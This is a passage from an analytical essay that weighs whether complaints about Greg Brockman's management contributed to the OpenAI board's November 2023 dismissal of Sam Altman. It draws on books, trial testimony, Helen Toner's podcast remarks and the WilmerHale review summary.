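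Minutes, messages between directors or a director's memory of the discussion would show whether the board weighed Brockman's fitness when it considered the complaints. The New Yorker reports that the directors discussed whether both Altman and Brockman were fit to lead, and Hao writes that Toner and Sutskever considered Brockman's board seat. The directors also removed him as chairman, which few boards would do without some thought. But he was also president, and a director can decide that someone should not oversee a company without deciding that he should not work there.

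The claim about Altman's dismissal is the hardest to support because it concerns motive. The best evidence would be a list of reasons written before the vote, or a statement by one of the four directors that Altman's handling of Brockman had influenced them. The complaints could have contributed without being decisive, by strengthening a case that would have succeeded anyway. They could also have affected the outcome by influencing only Sutskever, who wrote the memo, because the board needed four votes out of six.

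### The case that the complaints counted

Sutskever sent written criticisms of both men to the same directors. Hagey's account suggests that he did so within the same few weeks, although Sutskever gave no date for the Brockman memo in his deposition. According to MLex, Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the board "reviewed" that memo before firing Altman, though she was settling a dispute over evidence. The directors then acted against both men on the same day. Having read a colleague's criticisms of the two people who ran the company together, they would have found it hard to consider the two cases entirely separately.

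Murati reportedly said that Altman let Brockman go over her head, so criticism of Brockman could also count directly against Altman. A director who believed her might conclude that the company needed a different chief executive.

Altman's own words give this argument some support. In a message that OpenAI published on his return, he told staff, "Greg and I are partners in running this company," and added that they had "never quite figured out how to communicate that on the org chart". He meant this as a tribute, and plenty of founders work this way. But anyone who formally managed Brockman was therefore managing her own boss's partner. The message also agrees with part of what Murati reportedly told Toner, that the formal reporting line didn't describe how decisions were made.

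The two former directors' testimony is also consistent with the claim. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reported that McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership. These included resistance to oversight, lying, and the concerns that OpenAI's senior leaders were expressing. Murati and Sutskever, both senior leaders, had complained about Brockman. Field also lists management problems among the concerns that Toner said Murati and Sutskever had helped to advance. But neither account reports McCauley or Toner saying that Brockman was one of those problems.

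McCauley also said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others were "copying" dishonest behaviour. She did not name Brockman or anyone else, and the complaints about him in Hagey's and Hao's books are mostly that he was overbearing and hard to manage, not that he was dishonest.

### The reasons the directors gave

On 17 November the directors gave one reason for dismissing Altman, his lack of candour with the board, and they repeated it in a statement that Sunday. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) reports that the company told employees that weekend that the cause was a "breakdown in communications between Sam Altman and the board". The message ruled out malfeasance and anything to do with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. The passages MacLellan quotes do not mention Brockman.

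A text that Murati sent Altman early on the Monday also concerns him alone. According to Field, she wrote that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Most of the reported complaints about Brockman came from her, so if the directors shared them, they had little reason to hide that from her. But she was writing to Altman about his own job and had no need to mention anyone else's.

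Toner gave her first long public explanation in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. By her account, the directors were already talking "pretty seriously" about firing him, and all four who did so had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment, but Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty at the trial, where he called himself "an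 honest and trustworthy businessperson".

Toner's sworn testimony is consistent with the podcast. She said the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", "so no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She tied the pattern to Altman's honesty and candour and to his resistance to oversight.

Her deposition, which Heath excerpted, describes two incidents. D'Angelo was at a dinner where other guests asked him how OpenAI's startup fund worked. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board. The three independent directors told him this was inappropriate, and he dropped the idea.

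All of these examples concern Altman's dealings with the board or its independence. A president ignoring his manager would raise a question about Altman's candour only if Altman had hidden it from the directors, which he may have done. In Hagey's account, he pressured Murati until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that feedback included her complaint about Brockman, Altman was keeping the directors from hearing it. This is the most plausible way for the complaint to have contributed to the case against him, but nobody who voted has described it.

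The independent directors have said little about Brockman. Toner's one known criticism of him is that he and Altman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo. She then faults only Altman, saying he had promised to raise the supposed problem with D'Angelo and she later found that he had never tried to solve it. Piedmont Exedra's account of McCauley's testimony mentions Brockman only in connection with reports that he and Altman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Those calls came after the firing, so they can't have been a reason for it. D'Angelo, who was still on OpenAI's board in May 2026, does not seem to have spoken publicly about Brockman's part in the decision.

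The silence about Brockman in court is weak evidence, because the lawyers chose the questions and were asking about Altman. Toner had more freedom to choose what to discuss on the podcast. She was defending an unpopular decision, so she had good reason to use her strongest examples and leave out weaker ones. Her omission of Brockman suggests that complaints about him were not among her main reasons, but they could still have been a minor one.

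### Why did the board fire one man and keep the other?

The directors proposed to keep Brockman as president. They would hardly have done so if they had thought his management was bad enough to fire Altman for tolerating it. This is a good argument against any account in which Brockman's conduct was a main cause of the firing.

That argument is weaker if the directors blamed Altman for indulging Brockman. On that view, Brockman could ignore Murati because Altman would hear his appeals, and his board seat made him even harder to control. The terms of 17 November removed both advantages by putting Murati in Altman's place and taking Brockman off the board. A board that wanted to solve Murati's problem without losing a gifted engineer might have chosen these terms, but so might a board that had never heard her complaint, had fired Altman for dishonesty and wanted to keep as many senior people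 as it could.

Brockman's removal from the board needs more explanation, because once Altman was gone, the other four directors could have outvoted Brockman. The complaints about his management may have persuaded them to remove him anyway. They also had other reasons to distrust him. According to WIRED, Brockman testified that he had supported removing D'Angelo and, at some point, Toner. Or, regardless of the complaints, the directors may have expected a chairman so close to Altman to fight the decision and tell Altman what they were discussing.

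### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

According to the summary, a "breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman" led to the events of 17 November. WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of worry about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. The directors had broad discretion to fire him, but his conduct "did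 not mandate removal".

WilmerHale had to investigate Brockman's removal from the board, among other things, but the summary gives no reason for it. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' announcement of 17 November accurately described their decision and reasons. This supports the view that a lack of candour was the real reason they fired Altman. It doesn't explain why they removed Brockman, because the announcement gave no reason for that either.

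The passage in the summary of WilmerHale's review that comes closest to the complaints about Brockman is the statement that the old board believed its actions "would mitigate internal management challenges". That could refer to the quarrel between Murati and Brockman, Altman's own way of managing, or both. It at least shows that the directors were thinking about management, which is not among the causes WilmerHale ruled out.

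Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the review had found "a significant breakdown in trust between the prior board, and Sam and Greg", according to O'Brien and Hadero. The written version of the findings supports only the claim that the directors had lost trust in Altman. If Taylor chose his words carefully, WilmerHale found that they had lost trust in Brockman too. That would help to explain why they removed him from the board, and would make it more likely that they had weighed his fitness to lead.

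Taylor did not say what had caused the distrust. It could have come from the complaints about Brockman's management, but also from the attempt to remove D'Angelo or from Brockman's loyalty to Altman. And the directors could have distrusted both men without firing Altman because of Brockman. Taylor may also have been speaking loosely and treating the two men as a pair, since they had left and returned together and he was announcing the board's confidence in both. The lawyers and executives who prepared the written summary presumably worded it more carefully, but they were explaining Altman's dismissal and may have had no reason to mention Brockman.

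The new board restored Altman's seat that day. Gerut (2024) wrote in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that Brockman would also rejoin the board, but OpenAI announced only Altman's return. The new directors may have had doubts about Brockman as a director or wanted only one executive on the board.

The complaints may have played a part even though the summary does not mention them. As Gerut noted, the summary does not explain where the loss of trust came from. It also leaves out three things that Toner has given as examples of why the directors stopped trusting Altman: the startup fund, the release of ChatGPT and her paper. Treating omissions as denials would mean that WilmerHale rejected most of her account.

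McCauley's testimony shows how much a short summary can leave out. She agreed that Altman's alleged misstatements about safety reviews had contributed to his firing, whereas WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Both can be right if the directors objected to being misled rather than to the products. WilmerHale's full report could likewise discuss the complaints about Brockman at length, either as another source of mistrust or as a management problem.

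Some people close to the events doubted that the review was independent, or that OpenAI had been open about it. McCauley testified that she had worried Taylor might not be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director, according to Heath. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said that the firm had not told the public what happened, Lopatto and Field reported. But Zilis had left the board before the firing, and Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial. More importantly, OpenAI published the summary while declaring full confidence in Altman and Brockman. It had little reason to include criticism of Brockman when it had just decided to keep him as president, so the absence of such criticism is weak evidence that WilmerHale heard none.
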